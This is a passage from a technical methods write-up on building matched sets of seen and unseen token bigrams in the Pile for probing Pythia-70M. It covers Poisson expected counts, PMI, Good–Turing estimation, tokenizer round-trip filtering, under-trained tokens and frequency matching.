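The error can also go the other way. Suppose two tokens each occur a million times, only in court opinions, and court opinions make up a tenth of the corpus. Their occurrences are then spread over 30 billion positions instead of 300 billion, so the pair's expected count is 33 instead of 3.3. A count of zero has a one-in-28 probability of arising by chance when the expected count is 3.3, but is very unlikely to be chance when it is 33. If the documents have source labels, a researcher can remove much of this error by computing the expected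 count for each source separately and adding up the results.

Repeated text makes a pair more likely to have a count of zero by chance. English Wikipedia appears three times in the Pile, so each occurrence of a pair found only there is counted three times. An expected count of 3.3 then corresponds to 1.1 separate passages, and the probability of a zero count rises from 3.6 percent to 33 percent.

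Grammar also affects whether a pair is absent. The invented pair (marble, Tuesday) has an expected count of 30, so chance alone would almost never leave it out. But if "Tuesday" is only a tenth as common after nouns like "marble" as it is in general, the expected count falls to 3 and the probability of a zero count rises to 5 percent. The way nouns combine would then explain most of the absence, and anything specific to "marble" or "Tuesday" would explain very little.

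### Absent by chance or for a reason

Most zeros with a high expected count probably have one of four causes. Grammar may rule the pair out, as it does for "the" followed by "of" (though in a corpus this large, typing errors have surely produced even that pair). The pair may be grammatical but have no sensible meaning. The two tokens may belong to different formats, like the code and court opinions above. Or the tokenizer may always merge or split the text in a way that prevents the pair, a cause that needs a separate check.

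Some indirect evidence suggests that grammar is the main cause. In *Why So Down?* (2019), Salle and Villavicencio built word representations from different parts of a table of PMI values and tested them on tasks about meaning and grammar. Positive values, for words that occur together more often than chance predicts, provided most of the information about both, while negative values added almost only information about grammar. If that also holds for adjacent tokens, a set of surprising zeros will consist largely of ungrammatical pairs, and a probe that separates them from seen pairs may be detecting bad grammar.

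The absent pairs with the highest expected counts aren't necessarily the best unseen pairs. If a pair is absent for a reason other than chance, the model may respond to that reason rather than to the absence. Pairs that are absent by chance avoid this problem, but their tokens tend to be rarer, which brings back the confound of token frequency. The most useful candidates probably have expected counts between about 1 and 5. Their tokens are reasonably common, and chance leaves out about 37 percent of pairs with an expected count of 1 and 0.7 percent of those with an expected count of 5.

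### PMI and small counts

PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of the pair count to the expected count. If two tokens occur a million times each and the pair occurs 100 times, compared with an expected 3.33, the ratio is 100 / 3.33 = 30 and the PMI is 3.4 with natural logarithms.

Two tokens that occur only 1,000 times each have an expected count of 0.0000033 as a pair. If they appear together once, perhaps in a garbled file, their PMI is 12.6. "Social security", with its invented count of 1.5 million, had a PMI of only 5.7. *Distributional Measures* describes this as a general problem with PMI, which scores rare events too high. A researcher who used PMI to pick the "most familiar" pairs would get a list of odd pairs that appeared only once or twice in the training data.

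Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, derives how much an estimate of PMI varies from sample to sample. In the notation used here, the variance is approximately

1/c(a, b) − 1/c(a) − 1/c(b) + 2c(a, b)/(c(a) × c(b)) − 1/N

When the pair is much rarer than its tokens, the first term outweighs the rest, so the standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the pair count. This gives 0.01 for a count of 10,000, 0.1 for a count of 100 and 1 for a count of 1. An error of 1 in the natural logarithm means the ratio could easily be 2.7 times too high or too low.

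Even this is optimistic for the smallest counts, because the formula is an approximation for large samples. For a pair that occurs once, the usual 95 percent Poisson interval for the underlying average runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. Fan also assumes that tokens are drawn independently, and acknowledges that natural text violates this.

PMI also doesn't reflect how much evidence there is for an association. *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) points out that PMI stays the same if the pair count, both token counts and the corpus size all grow by the same factor. A pair that occurs 3 times against an expected count of 1 therefore has the same PMI as one that occurs 3,000 times against an expected count of 1,000. Chance would produce a count at least that high about 8 percent of the time for the first pair and practically never for the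 second.

The 2013 paper corrects for this by adding a safety margin to the expected count before taking the logarithm. The margin is c(a) × t, where t = √(−ln δ / (2c(a))) and δ is the false-alarm risk the researcher accepts. With δ = 0.05, the margin for "social security" is about 8,700, and its score falls from 5.7 to 4.7. For rarer pairs, the margin is much too large. If both tokens occur a million times and the pair occurs 100 times, the margin is about 1,200, so the score is negative, even though chance would essentially never produce 100 occurrences when the expected count is 3.3. For such pairs, comparing the count directly with the Poisson distribution works better.

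PMI is undefined for absent pairs, so Salle and Villavicencio describe a common practice of setting it to zero for them and for every pair with a negative value. This is convenient for building word representations, but in a set of bigrams it would give the same score to an absent pair with an expected count of 333, an absent pair of two obscure fragments, and a pair that occurs exactly as often as chance predicts. Adding a small constant to every count doesn't help much. All absent pairs then have the same adjusted count, so their scores differ only because of their tokens' frequencies, which are the confound the researcher is trying to remove.

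PMI is useful for describing frequent pairs, but the labels should come from the pair count, with the expected count recorded next to it.

### The probability of all unseen pairs together

A count of zero gives little information about the probability of that pair, but the number of rare pairs in a corpus gives an estimate of the total probability of all absent pairs. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, puts this total at n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of different pairs that occur exactly once and N is the total number of pair occurrences. If pairs that occur once make up 5 percent of all pair occurrences in a text, about 5 percent of the pair occurrences in further text of the same kind should be new pairs.

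Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, gives a full derivation, which is short for the case of zero. Let p be the true probability of some pair. The pair is missing from a corpus of N pairs with probability (1 − p)^N, and if it is missing, it adds p to the probability that the next pair is new. On average, then, the unseen pairs hold a total probability of

the sum of p × (1 − p)^N over all possible pairs.

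In a corpus with one more pair, N + 1 in total, a given pair occurs exactly once with probability (N + 1) × p × (1 − p)^N, because its one occurrence could be in any of N + 1 places. Adding this up over all possible pairs gives the expected number of one-offs, which is N + 1 times the sum above. So the total probability of unseen pairs equals the expected number of one-offs divided by N + 1. Replacing the expected number with the observed number, n₁, and N + 1 with N gives the estimate n₁/N.

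The same reasoning gives a corrected count for pairs that occur r times:

r* = (r + 1) × n₍r+1₎ / n₍r₎

Here n₍r₎ is the number of different pairs that occur exactly r times. Chen uses a corpus of three sentences, "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "she read a book by Cher". They contain 12 word pairs. Ten occur once, and "read a" occurs twice. An estimated 10/12, or 83 percent, of the pairs in further text would be new, which is reasonable for such a tiny corpus. The corrected count of a pair that occurs once is 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. For "read a" the formula gives 3 × 0/1 = 0, which is absurd, because no pair occurs three times. In practice one has to smooth out such gaps in the n₍r₎ values before applying the formula.

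For the Pile, suppose that 300 million pairs occur exactly once and 1.5 billion of the 2.5 billion possible pairs never occur (both numbers are invented). The absent pairs then hold 300 million / 300 billion, or 0.1 percent, of the probability. Dividing this equally gives each absent pair a corrected count of 0.2, or about one occurrence in 1.5 trillion tokens. The true figure is probably higher for pairs that can occur, because the 1.5 billion includes pairs that the tokenizer never produces. Repeated text also lowers the estimate, since a pair that appears in one Wikipedia article has a count of three instead of one.

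### Telling unseen pairs apart

The Good–Turing estimate gives all absent pairs the same probability, which is clearly wrong. In Chen's example, neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" appears in the corpus, but "burnish the" should be more probable because "the" is much more common than "thou".

Slava Katz's 1987 back-off method, which Chen also describes, leaves counts above 5 as they are and lowers smaller ones in line with the Good–Turing estimate. Lowering them frees some probability for the absent pairs. The method assumes that the two words in these pairs are independent, so it divides the freed probability in proportion to how common the second word is.

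Church and Gale (1991) also used the frequency of the first word. They sorted pairs into about 35 groups by the product of the two words' probabilities and applied the Good–Turing estimate within each group. That product is the expected count divided by N, so the pairs in each group have similar expected counts. A dataset builder can use the same grouping to test the Poisson formula. If the formula predicts 3.6 percent zeros for a group and the corpus has 40 percent, then most of the zeros in that group aren't due to chance.

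Dagan, Pereira and Lee (1994), in *Similarity-Based Estimation of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, went further by using evidence from similar words. To estimate how likely b is to follow a, their method finds up to 60 words whose successors resemble those of a, and checks how often b follows them. Words more similar to a get more weight. The estimate also includes the frequency of b itself, with a weight of only 15 percent.

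They took their counts from 40.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested the method on another 18,000 words, in which 10.6 percent of the pairs were unseen. On these pairs, the method's perplexity was 20 percent lower than that of Katz's method. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the next word as hard to predict, so lower is better.) Over the whole test text the improvement was only 2.4 percent, because most pairs had already been seen.

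A later experiment comes closer to a controlled set. In *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, Dagan, Lee and Pereira collected verbs and their objects from 44 million words of news text. They held back a fifth of the pairs and kept for testing the 17,152 that didn't occur in the rest. Each question gave a noun and two verbs of similar frequency, such as "make" and "take", and the method had to pick the verb that had really occurred with the noun. With frequency matched, Katz's method was wrong 51 to 52 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The similarity-based methods did almost 40 percent better.

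So unseen pairs vary widely in plausibility, even when their words are equally common, and counts of pairs containing similar words can detect some of this variation. A language model can very likely detect it too. This suggests ranking the absent pairs by how often b follows tokens similar to a, and choosing from the top of the list. These pairs are more likely to be grammatical and sensible. They are also the absent pairs that the model is most likely to treat as familiar, so a difference between seen and unseen pairs will be harder to find, but any difference that remains is less likely to arise because the unseen pairs are nonsense.

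### Counting only part of the corpus

Researchers sometimes count pairs in only a sample of the corpus to save time. In a random 10 percent sample, each occurrence of a pair has a 90 percent chance of being left out. If a pair occurs 10 times in the full corpus, the sample misses all 10 occurrences with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

| Occurrences in the full corpus | Probability that a 10% sample has none |
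|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 22 | 10% |
| 44 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

The accuracy of the "absent" label depends on how many pairs with a zero count in the sample do occur in the full corpus. Suppose a list of candidates contains 1,000 absent pairs and 1,000 pairs that occur 10 times each. All of the absent pairs and about 349 of the others are missing from the sample, so 26 percent of the pairs labelled absent are present in the corpus. If the other pairs occur only once each, the share is 47 percent.

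The table assumes that occurrences are sampled independently, but researchers usually sample whole documents or files, and a pair's occurrences may cluster in a few of them. If all 10 occurrences of a pair are in two documents, the sample misses the pair 81 percent of the time instead of 35 percent.

Even a nearly complete count misses some rare pairs. The finished table for the deduplicated Pile may lack a tenth of the text, judging by the size of its first file. If so, about 10 percent of the pairs that occur once would look absent, along with 1 percent of those that occur twice.

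A sample is enough to identify frequent pairs. A pair with 10,000 occurrences will appear about 1,000 times in a 10 percent sample, give or take 30. To save computation, one can use a sample to choose the frequent pairs and to drop candidates for the absent group that appear in it, then count the remaining candidates in the full text.

### Where to draw the lines

A pair that occurs once is technically seen, but there's little reason to expect the model to have learned it. Training adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text, so a single occurrence contributes to one adjustment, along with everything else in the batch, and later adjustments can undo its effect. Pythia-70M also has far too few parameters to store every pair. In the invented example above, the corpus contains a billion different pairs, more than ten for every parameter.

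A result from Dagan and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they deleted all one-offs from their verb–object counts, which removed 14 percent of the data, every method got worse, even one that weighted other words at random. They concluded that even extremely rare pairs should be treated differently from unseen ones. However, their methods stored each count exactly and combined many counts in every estimate. One-offs can be useful in bulk even if no particular one has a lasting effect on a neural network.

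If the seen group includes every pair with a count of at least 1, it will probably contain many pairs that the model treats like unseen ones, and a probe may fail for that reason alone. A single false or missing occurrence will also be enough to put some pairs in the wrong group. It is better to leave a gap between the groups, for example by defining "frequent" as at least 1,000 occurrences and "absent" as none, and discarding the pairs in between. No ordinary counting error will then turn a frequent pair into an absent one.

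Even with the gap, an incomplete count can put some rare pairs in the absent group. These pairs hardly appeared in the model's training data, so they matter less than frequent ones would.

### Evidence that the effect of frequency is gradual

*Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (Kapatsinski, 2026), a study of a small artificial language, suggests that there's no natural boundary between rare and frequent. Kapatsinski asked how a language model predicts the next token after a context it has seen only a few times. A statistician would use adaptive partial pooling, which combines the few observations from that context with observations from similar contexts and gives more weight to the context's own data as they accumulate. In the simplest form, that weight is n/(n + k), where n is the number of observations from the context and k depends on how much the contexts differ from one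 another. With k = 10, the weight rises without any threshold, from 9 percent after one observation to 50 percent after ten and 99 percent after a thousand.

Kapatsinski trained GPT-2 on strings of three tokens. The first was one of 110 tokens newly added to the vocabulary, the middle one was X or Y, and the last was A or B. Ten of the new tokens could come before one of the middle tokens, and the remaining 100 could come before the other. The first two tokens formed the context, and both influenced whether A or B came next. A few contexts were common and most were rare. Each dataset had 1,000 strings. For each setting, Kapatsinski generated 50 datasets, trained GPT-2 on each for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data), and fitted a hierarchical regression, a statistical model that performs partial pooling, to the same data.

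After one epoch, GPT-2 had learned the difference between X and Y but treated all contexts that shared a middle token alike. It matched the true probabilities best after 11 epochs. The coefficients below show what its predictions depended on at that point, compared with those of the regression.

| Influence on the prediction | GPT-2, epoch 11 | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all contexts with the same middle token | 2.88 | 2.68 |
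| What followed this particular context | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Change in the first influence as the context gets more frequent | −0.06 | −0.035 |
| Change in the second influence as the context gets more frequent | 0.067 | 0.036 |

So the more often a context had occurred, the more GPT-2 relied on it rather than on the group average. This frequency effect shrank with further training and was no longer statistically significant by epoch 40, although the group average still had some influence at epoch 50. But the frequency effect didn't shrink when Kapatsinski measured the predictions in log odds instead of probabilities.

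For bigrams, this is a reason to expect gradual differences, with the model treating a rare pair largely like other pairs of its kind. But the experiment can't separate pair frequency from token frequency. Each of the 110 tokens occurs before only one middle token, so c(a, X) always equals c(a), and a rare pair always has a rare first token. The experiment also measures predictions rather than activations, in a model that read the same thousand strings many times. Kapatsinski argues that a larger corpus from the same artificial grammar would have the same effect as more epochs, but acknowledges that real grammars depend on more than the categories in this one.

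### Two groups or several

If frequency has a gradual effect, splitting the pairs into two groups discards information. The alternative is a series of bins, each covering counts about ten times as large as the one before (1–9, 10–99, 100–999 and so on), with a separate bin for zero. With bins this wide, moderate counting errors usually leave a pair in the same bin. For example, a pair with a count of 3 in the deduplicated corpus may have appeared up to six times in training, which still puts it in the first bin.

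Bins are better for finding how many occurrences it takes before the model responds differently, because the researcher doesn't have to guess the number in advance. They can also expose a misleading result. If the activations differ between absent pairs and all the others, but don't change between 1 occurrence and 100,000, the probe is probably detecting something odd about the absent pairs. A steady change across the bins is better evidence of an effect of exposure, but not proof, because more frequent pairs also tend to make more sense.

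Using several bins requires enough pairs in each, with tokens of similar frequency across bins. With only a few hundred usable absent pairs, two widely separated groups are the better choice. They also suit a first experiment, because if a probe can't distinguish pairs with thousands of occurrences from pairs with none, there's little point in looking for finer differences.

The scheme below could work for Pythia-70M. The cut-offs are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how many pairs remain after the later steps.

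| Label | Pair count | Role in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1,000 or more | Seen group for training and testing the probe |
| (none) | 10–999 | Left out, or divided into bins for a graded test |
| Rare | 1–9 | Separate test of whether the probe's output is closer to that for frequent or absent pairs |
| Absent | 0 in a complete count | Unseen group, subdivided by expected count |

The dataset should store c(a), c(b), c(a, b) and the expected count for every pair along with its label. Anyone who doubts the cut-offs can then change them and rerun the analysis without recounting 300 billion tokens.

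## Removing pairs that the tokenizer makes impossible or abnormal

Sorting the absent pairs by expected count puts pairs such as " the" followed by "re" near the top. Suppose " the" occurs 10 billion times in the corpus and "re" 200 million times (both counts are invented). About 6.7 million occurrences of the pair would be expected by chance, but its count is zero because the tokenizer always merges the two pieces into the single token " there", just as it merges (lo, w) in the toy vocabulary.

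A pair of tokens that together spell " there" is unseen by definition, but it is useless for testing familiarity because the model has read that word a huge number of times, though never split into these two tokens.

### Why the tokenizer never produces the pair

A byte-pair tokenizer encodes text by applying its merges in the order it learned them. The table shows the process for " there" with a short, invented merge list. The symbol ␣ stands for a space.

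| Merge | Tokens after the merge |
|---|---|
| (start) | ␣, t, h, e, r, e |
| 1. ␣ with t | ␣t, h, e, r, e |
| 2. h with e | ␣t, he, r, e |
| 3. r with e | ␣t, he, re |
| 4. ␣t with he | ␣the, re |
| 5. ␣the with re | ␣there |

After the fourth merge, the text consists of exactly this pair, and the fifth merge joins it. The tokenizer stops only when no merge applies, so two tokens that a merge can join don't normally stay next to each other. A vocabulary with 50,000 merges rules out about 50,000 pairs in this way.

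Some pairs are impossible even though no merge joins them. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Th" followed by "ing" in GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing". GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order of the merges, and "hing" is token 722 while "Th" is token 817. So the tokenizer presumably joins "h" to "ing" before it can join "T" to "h", which leaves "T" on its own.

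### The round-trip test

A researcher can find these pairs without studying the merges. The procedure is to decode the two tokens into text, encode that text with the model's tokenizer, and keep the pair only if the same two tokens come back. Vieira and colleagues call this the round-trip test and list some results for GPT-2:

| Pair | Tokens that come back | Canonical? |
|---|---|---|
| (t, he) | the | No |
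| (th, e) | the | No |
| (Th, ing) | T, hing | No |
| (th, x) | th, x | Yes |

The pair (th, x) passes because no merge applies to it, so a pair can be canonical without making any sense.

The test encodes each pair alone, but with byte-pair encoding, a pair that fails it can't occur in longer text either. If the tokenizer leaves a and b next to each other in a longer text, no merge joined part of a to the text before it or part of b to the text after it. The merges inside the two tokens therefore happened just as they would without the surrounding text, so encoding the pair alone would give the same two tokens.

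*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) proves that a token sequence is invalid exactly when no text encodes to it. Vieira and colleagues show that a sequence of any length is canonical if and only if every pair of adjacent tokens in it is canonical. So if a researcher inserts a canonical pair into a longer prompt and the tokenizer produced the rest of the prompt, they only need to check the places where the pieces join.

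The tokenizer rules out few pairs. According to Vieira and colleagues, a complete map of the permitted pairs for GPT-2 would have nearly 2.5 billion entries, which is almost every possible pair. But many of the excluded pairs are pieces of common words, so they are probably much more frequent among unseen pairs with a high expected count than among pairs in general. Those unseen pairs are the ones researchers search for informative absences.

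For large numbers of pairs, Vieira and colleagues offer a faster test that doesn't encode anything. It checks whether a piece at the end of the first token would merge with a piece at the start of the second before the merges that build the two tokens. For example, "Th" followed by "ing" is impossible because the merge of "h" and "ing" comes before the merge that makes "Th".

### Where the test fails

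The proof assumes that the tokenizer only merges, but most tokenizers first cut the text into chunks, mainly at spaces and punctuation, and then merge only within each chunk. A space usually goes with the word after it, so " marble" and " Tuesday" are in different chunks and can't merge. Pairs of whole words with leading spaces therefore pass the test.

But the tokenizer's cuts can depend on the surrounding text. In GPT-2's tokenizer, two line breaks at the end of a text become one token. If a word follows them, the tokenizer puts each line break in its own chunk, so they stay separate. Decoding and re-encoding just the two line breaks returns the single token, so the pair fails the test even though it occurs in ordinary text. Vieira and colleagues describe such exceptions as rare. They handled them by running their test over correctly encoded text and listing the pairs it wrongly rejected.

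A researcher with corpus counts already has such a list: the failing pairs whose count is above zero. If these pairs contain only line breaks, spaces or punctuation, the chunking rule is the likely explanation. If (" the", "re") has a count of 40,000, the pipeline contains a mistake. For example, the counts may come from an index built with another tokenizer, or the token numbers in the table may be off by one. A count of 1 or 2 more likely comes from a join between documents or training sequences.

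Even the right tokenizer can give different results in different versions of the software. *Fishing for Magikarp* reports that more than 200 tokens in the OLMo tokenizer, which is based on the same vocabulary as Pythia's, failed a round trip on their own. All were combinations of spaces and line breaks. Yet many had evidently occurred in OLMo's training text, and the discrepancy was partly due to a change in version 0.14 of the tokenizer library. Libraries can also differ from each other. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund, 2023) formally defines the versions of byte-pair encoding in the SentencePiece and Hugging Face libraries and examines how they relate. The safest choice is to run the test with the library and version that the model's developers used.

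### How models handle impossible pairs

Impossible pairs never appear in a model's training data, but the model still gives them some probability. Vieira and colleagues calculated how much GPT-2's predictions improve when it can generate only canonical sequences. For the smallest GPT-2, the improvement was 1.9 bits per text. By their formula, only about a quarter of the texts it generates, when limited to 1,024 tokens, are entirely canonical.

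Many of the models' most frequent impossible pairs spell ordinary words. The smallest GPT-2 produced " normal" followed by "ized" about once in 1,700 texts, and a larger version produced " Congress" followed by "man". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave language models unusual splits of the same text and found that their performance on various tasks was robust to this.

Impossible pairs could shift an experiment's result in either direction. Some might make the unseen group look more familiar, because the model handles them much like the words they spell. Others might make it look stranger, because the model has no experience with such input. Even if the model still performs a task well on these pairs, its activations may differ from those for the normal tokenization. Because the overall effect is hard to predict, it is better to remove the pairs than to try to correct for them.

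### Leading spaces and capitals

A leading space changes a word's tokens, as with "Harvard", and so does capitalization. The forms "marble", " marble", " Marble" and " MARBLE" therefore have separate counts.

A researcher working from a word list can easily encode "marble" and "Tuesday" separately, without leading spaces, so that the resulting tokens spell "marbleTuesday". Such joined text is rare or absent even when the two words often occur together, so the pair would get a false "unseen" label. Printing the decoded text of a few dozen pairs is enough to spot the problem.

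Black and colleagues say that the GPT-NeoX tokenizer treats the first word of a text as if it had a space before it, unlike GPT-2's tokenizer. Whether a particular copy does this depends on its settings. If it does, every pair whose first token has no leading space may fail the round trip, because the tokenizer adds a space when it encodes the text again. Encoding a single word without a leading space shows whether the copy adds one.

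A pair can also be absent with one capitalization and common with another. Suppose (" marble", " Tuesday") has a count of zero, but "Marble Tuesday" appears 400 times in the corpus. The model may have learned something about the combination that carries over to the absent form. A researcher can therefore require absent pairs to be missing in every form, which means checking nine strings if each word has lower-case, capitalized and all-capital versions.

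The pair table can't always be used to check this, because many capitalized forms are more than one token. A string index is more convenient. Searching for "marble Tuesday" without a leading space also finds occurrences that follow a space. As with any string search, only a count of zero is conclusive.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. A byte-based tokenizer can split a character, especially a rare one, across tokens. Vieira and colleagues use the hugging-face emoji as an example. It takes four bytes, and the first three aren't valid text on their own.

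Many libraries hide the resulting error by dropping the incomplete bytes or inserting a replacement symbol. The round trip then encodes different text from what the tokens contain, so an ordinary pair can fail. Vieira and colleagues avoided this by writing their own version of byte-pair encoding that works directly on bytes. For a set of English bigrams, it is simpler to leave out every token that doesn't decode to complete characters.

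UTF-8 uses only 243 of the 256 possible bytes, so a vocabulary that includes all 256, like GPT-2's, has 13 single-byte tokens that can't occur in valid text and should never appear in training. A model can still generate them. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) argues that byte-level tokenizers unavoidably allow language models to produce ill-formed text.

### Special tokens and padding

Developers add some tokens to the vocabulary by hand, such as the end-of-text marker. These special tokens usually bypass the chunking rule, and the tokens next to them provide little information about language. For example, the count for the end-of-text marker followed by " The" is just the number of documents that start with " The".

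Special tokens are not necessarily unseen. *Fishing for Magikarp* reports that tokens one would expect to be unused, such as a mask token, often occur in the training data. This is probably because code and tutorials about language models mention them in ordinary text.

Pairs with Pythia's extra tokens for runs of spaces are mostly about indentation, and a researcher can remove them along with the special tokens.

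An embedding table may also have more rows than the tokenizer has tokens, and the extra rows don't correspond to any text. A program that loops over the table's rows instead of the tokenizer's vocabulary would pair the extra rows with real tokens and add thousands of meaningless pairs to the unseen group.

### Under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens such as "FFIRMED" can decode to normal text and pass the round-trip test. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) notes that developers rarely identify them.

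Some tokens are by-products of byte-pair encoding, which builds long tokens by merging shorter ones. A shorter token stays in the vocabulary even if it hardly ever occurs by itself. Pythia's " affidav" is probably left over from " affidavit", and " taxp" from " taxpayer". Both start with a space, so a filter that only checks for leading spaces would keep them.

Requiring a high expected count doesn't remove these tokens either. If " the" occurs 10 billion times in a corpus of 300 billion tokens, a second token needs only 30 occurrences for the pair to reach an expected count of 1. A set of unseen pairs could therefore meet the requirement and still contain many tokens that the model has barely learned.

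*Fishing for Magikarp* detects under-trained tokens from the model's parameters. Pythia has separate input and output embeddings, so a token's input embedding gets useful updates only when the token occurs in the training text. The input embeddings of rare tokens therefore tend to stay short, and the method ranks tokens by the length of their input embeddings.

Some models use a single table for both input and output embeddings. Each training step changes even the embeddings of tokens that never occur, because the model learns to give those tokens a low probability. This pushes all the unused embeddings in a similar direction. The method therefore averages the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, then ranks the other tokens by how much their embeddings differ in direction from that average, measured by cosine distance.

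The method then tests the 2 percent of tokens that rank as most suspicious. It gives the model repetitive prompts that would make a normal token a very likely output, and confirms a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 percent for every prompt. In a Pythia model with about 7 billion parameters, the test confirmed 14 of 993 candidates. It confirmed 178 in OLMo 7B, which has nearly the same vocabulary, so a tokenizer that suits one corpus can fit another poorly. Testing almost all of OLMo's vocabulary instead of the top 2 percent raised the number only from 175 to 191. The 175 differs slightly from the 178 because the two figures come from separate parts of the analysis.

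Vector length is a slightly less clear signal in Pythia than in some other models. Training often includes weight decay, which gradually shrinks parameters, but Pythia's software applied it only to embeddings in use. Unused embeddings therefore didn't shrink to zero, but they were still short enough for length to be a good predictor.

Since the Pile is public, a minimum unigram count is a more direct filter for Pythia-70M than the embeddings, which can serve as a check. If a token has a high count but a very short embedding, the count may be wrong or all the occurrences may come from a few documents. For the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for program code, *Fishing for Magikarp* traced several under-trained tokens to single documents in the tokenizer's training data. A count of the documents containing each token is therefore useful alongside its unigram count.

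### What an untrained embedding can do to the activations

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, shows that untrained embeddings can have a strong effect. Cacioli trained small transformers, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, on artificial sentences that described made-up objects by shape, colour and texture. Eight nouns never appeared in training. Cacioli compared their activations with those for trained nouns using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

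| Nouns compared at layer 6 | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Trained nouns with each other | 0.728 |
| New nouns with each other | about 0.999 |
| New nouns with each other, after replacing their embeddings with those of trained nouns | 0.735 |

The model's representations of the new nouns were almost indistinguishable, and they were already very similar in the first layer. Replacing the nouns' embeddings removed the effect, so the untrained embeddings caused the problem, and the rest of the model could process the new nouns normally.

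If many unseen pairs in a bigram experiment ended in never-trained tokens like these, their activations would cluster tightly, and a probe could separate them from the seen pairs almost perfectly.

The 0.999 figure probably doesn't apply to Pythia. Cacioli's models use one table for both reading and predicting tokens, so training may have pushed the unused embeddings together, as described above. In Pythia, the input embeddings of unused tokens are more likely to stay near their random starting values and to differ from one another. A probe could still recognize these embeddings by their length, for example, so the filter is necessary for both sets of models.

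### The filters in order

Filtering single tokens first saves work, because there are only about 50,000 of them and each one removed eliminates about 100,000 ordered pairs. The single-token filters and the round-trip test should apply to both seen and unseen pairs. Otherwise the filtering itself creates a difference between the groups. If only the unseen group is limited to whole words, for instance, a probe can score well by detecting word fragments in the seen group.

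| Step | What to keep | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary vocabulary items, without special tokens, padding rows or runs of spaces | Their neighbours depend on formatting or don't exist | No results about document boundaries or indentation |
| 2 | Tokens that decode to complete characters | Libraries may alter partial characters during the round trip | Loses many emoji and some text in other scripts |
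| 3 | Tokens that come back unchanged when encoded alone | The tokenizer may never produce the others | Almost none |
| 4 | Tokens above a minimum count, in enough different documents | Under-trained embeddings can produce unusual activations | No results about very rare words |
| 5 | Whole words with a leading space | Avoids most problems with merges and spacing | No results about word fragments, punctuation or much of program code |
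| 6 | Pairs that pass the round-trip test | Removes pairs that text can't produce | Loses a few real pairs, mostly of line breaks and punctuation |
| 7 | Among the absent pairs, those that are also absent with other capitalization | The model may know the combination in another form | Fewer unseen pairs, and probably odder ones |

Step 4 only removes tokens that the model hardly learned. The remaining tokens still differ in frequency, which requires matching.

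Step 5 needs more than a check for a leading space, because " affidav" has one but is only a fragment. A dictionary helps, but a method based on the pair table also works for names. The token after a whole word usually starts with a space or is a punctuation mark, while the token after a fragment usually continues the word. A researcher can calculate how often each token is followed by a space or punctuation mark, and drop the tokens for which this is rare.

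Step 5 also has the biggest drawback, because it removes (Har, vard) and every other pair within a word, and joining fragments into words may be one of the main things a small model uses bigrams for. Results from a probe on whole-word pairs are therefore weak evidence about fragments. To study fragments, researchers can build a separate set that skips step 5 and relies on the round-trip test to remove most of the impossible pairs. Plenty of whole-word pairs remain after step 5. For example, if a hypothetical 15,000 tokens passed the first five steps, they would form 225 million ordered pairs.

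With Pythia's tokenizer, pairs that pass step 5 should also pass step 6, so any failures point to a mistake in the code. This isn't true of every tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) discusses SuperBPE, which starts merging across the boundaries between chunks once its vocabulary reaches a certain size. Two common words can then become a single token, which makes the pair of separate tokens as impossible as " the" followed by "re". With such a tokenizer, the round-trip test is essential even for whole words.

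## Matching the two groups for token frequency

After filtering, the remaining tokens can still differ in frequency by a factor of thousands. Absent pairs drawn at random will mostly contain the rarer tokens, while seen pairs will mostly contain the common ones. A probe can then separate the two groups using only the frequency of individual tokens.

### Why absent pairs contain rarer tokens

Suppose that 15,000 tokens passed the filters. Of these, 3,000 occur 3 million times each and 12,000 occur 100,000 times each, in a corpus of 300 billion tokens (all invented numbers). If tokens combined independently, the Poisson formula would give these shares of absent pairs:

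| Tokens in the pair | Possible pairs | Expected count | Share absent | Absent pairs | Seen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both common | 9 million | 30 | 0% | 0 | 9 million |
| One common, one rare | 72 million | 1 | 37% | 26 million | 46 million |
| Both rare | 144 million | 0.033 | 97% | 139 million | 5 million |

Both tokens are rare in 84 percent of the unseen pairs but in 8 percent of the seen ones. In a set with equal numbers of each, a rule that labels a pair "unseen" when both tokens are rare and "seen" otherwise would be right 88 percent of the time. It would reach this accuracy even though tokens in this corpus occur independently of one another, which leaves nothing to learn about particular pairs.

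The gap widens if the researcher draws seen pairs from running text instead of from a list that contains each pair once, because frequent pairs then come up more often. The first token is rare in 92 percent of the unseen pairs, 46 percent of the seen pairs drawn from the list, and 12 percent of the seen pairs drawn from running text.

Natural text shows the same pattern. Chambers and Jurafsky (2010), in *Improving the Use of Pseudo-Words for Evaluating Selectional Preferences*, took verbs and the nouns that go with them from *New York Times* articles and checked which pairs also occurred in a separate training corpus. Verbs from the rarest tenth of the vocabulary made up 24.6 percent of the verbs in unseen pairs and 4.5 percent of those in seen pairs. For nouns the gap was much smaller, 13.3 percent against 8.9 percent. All these pairs came from real sentences, so the gap exists even when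 the unseen pairs make sense. The gap can also differ between the two positions, which is a reason to match each position separately.

### Matching within a tolerance

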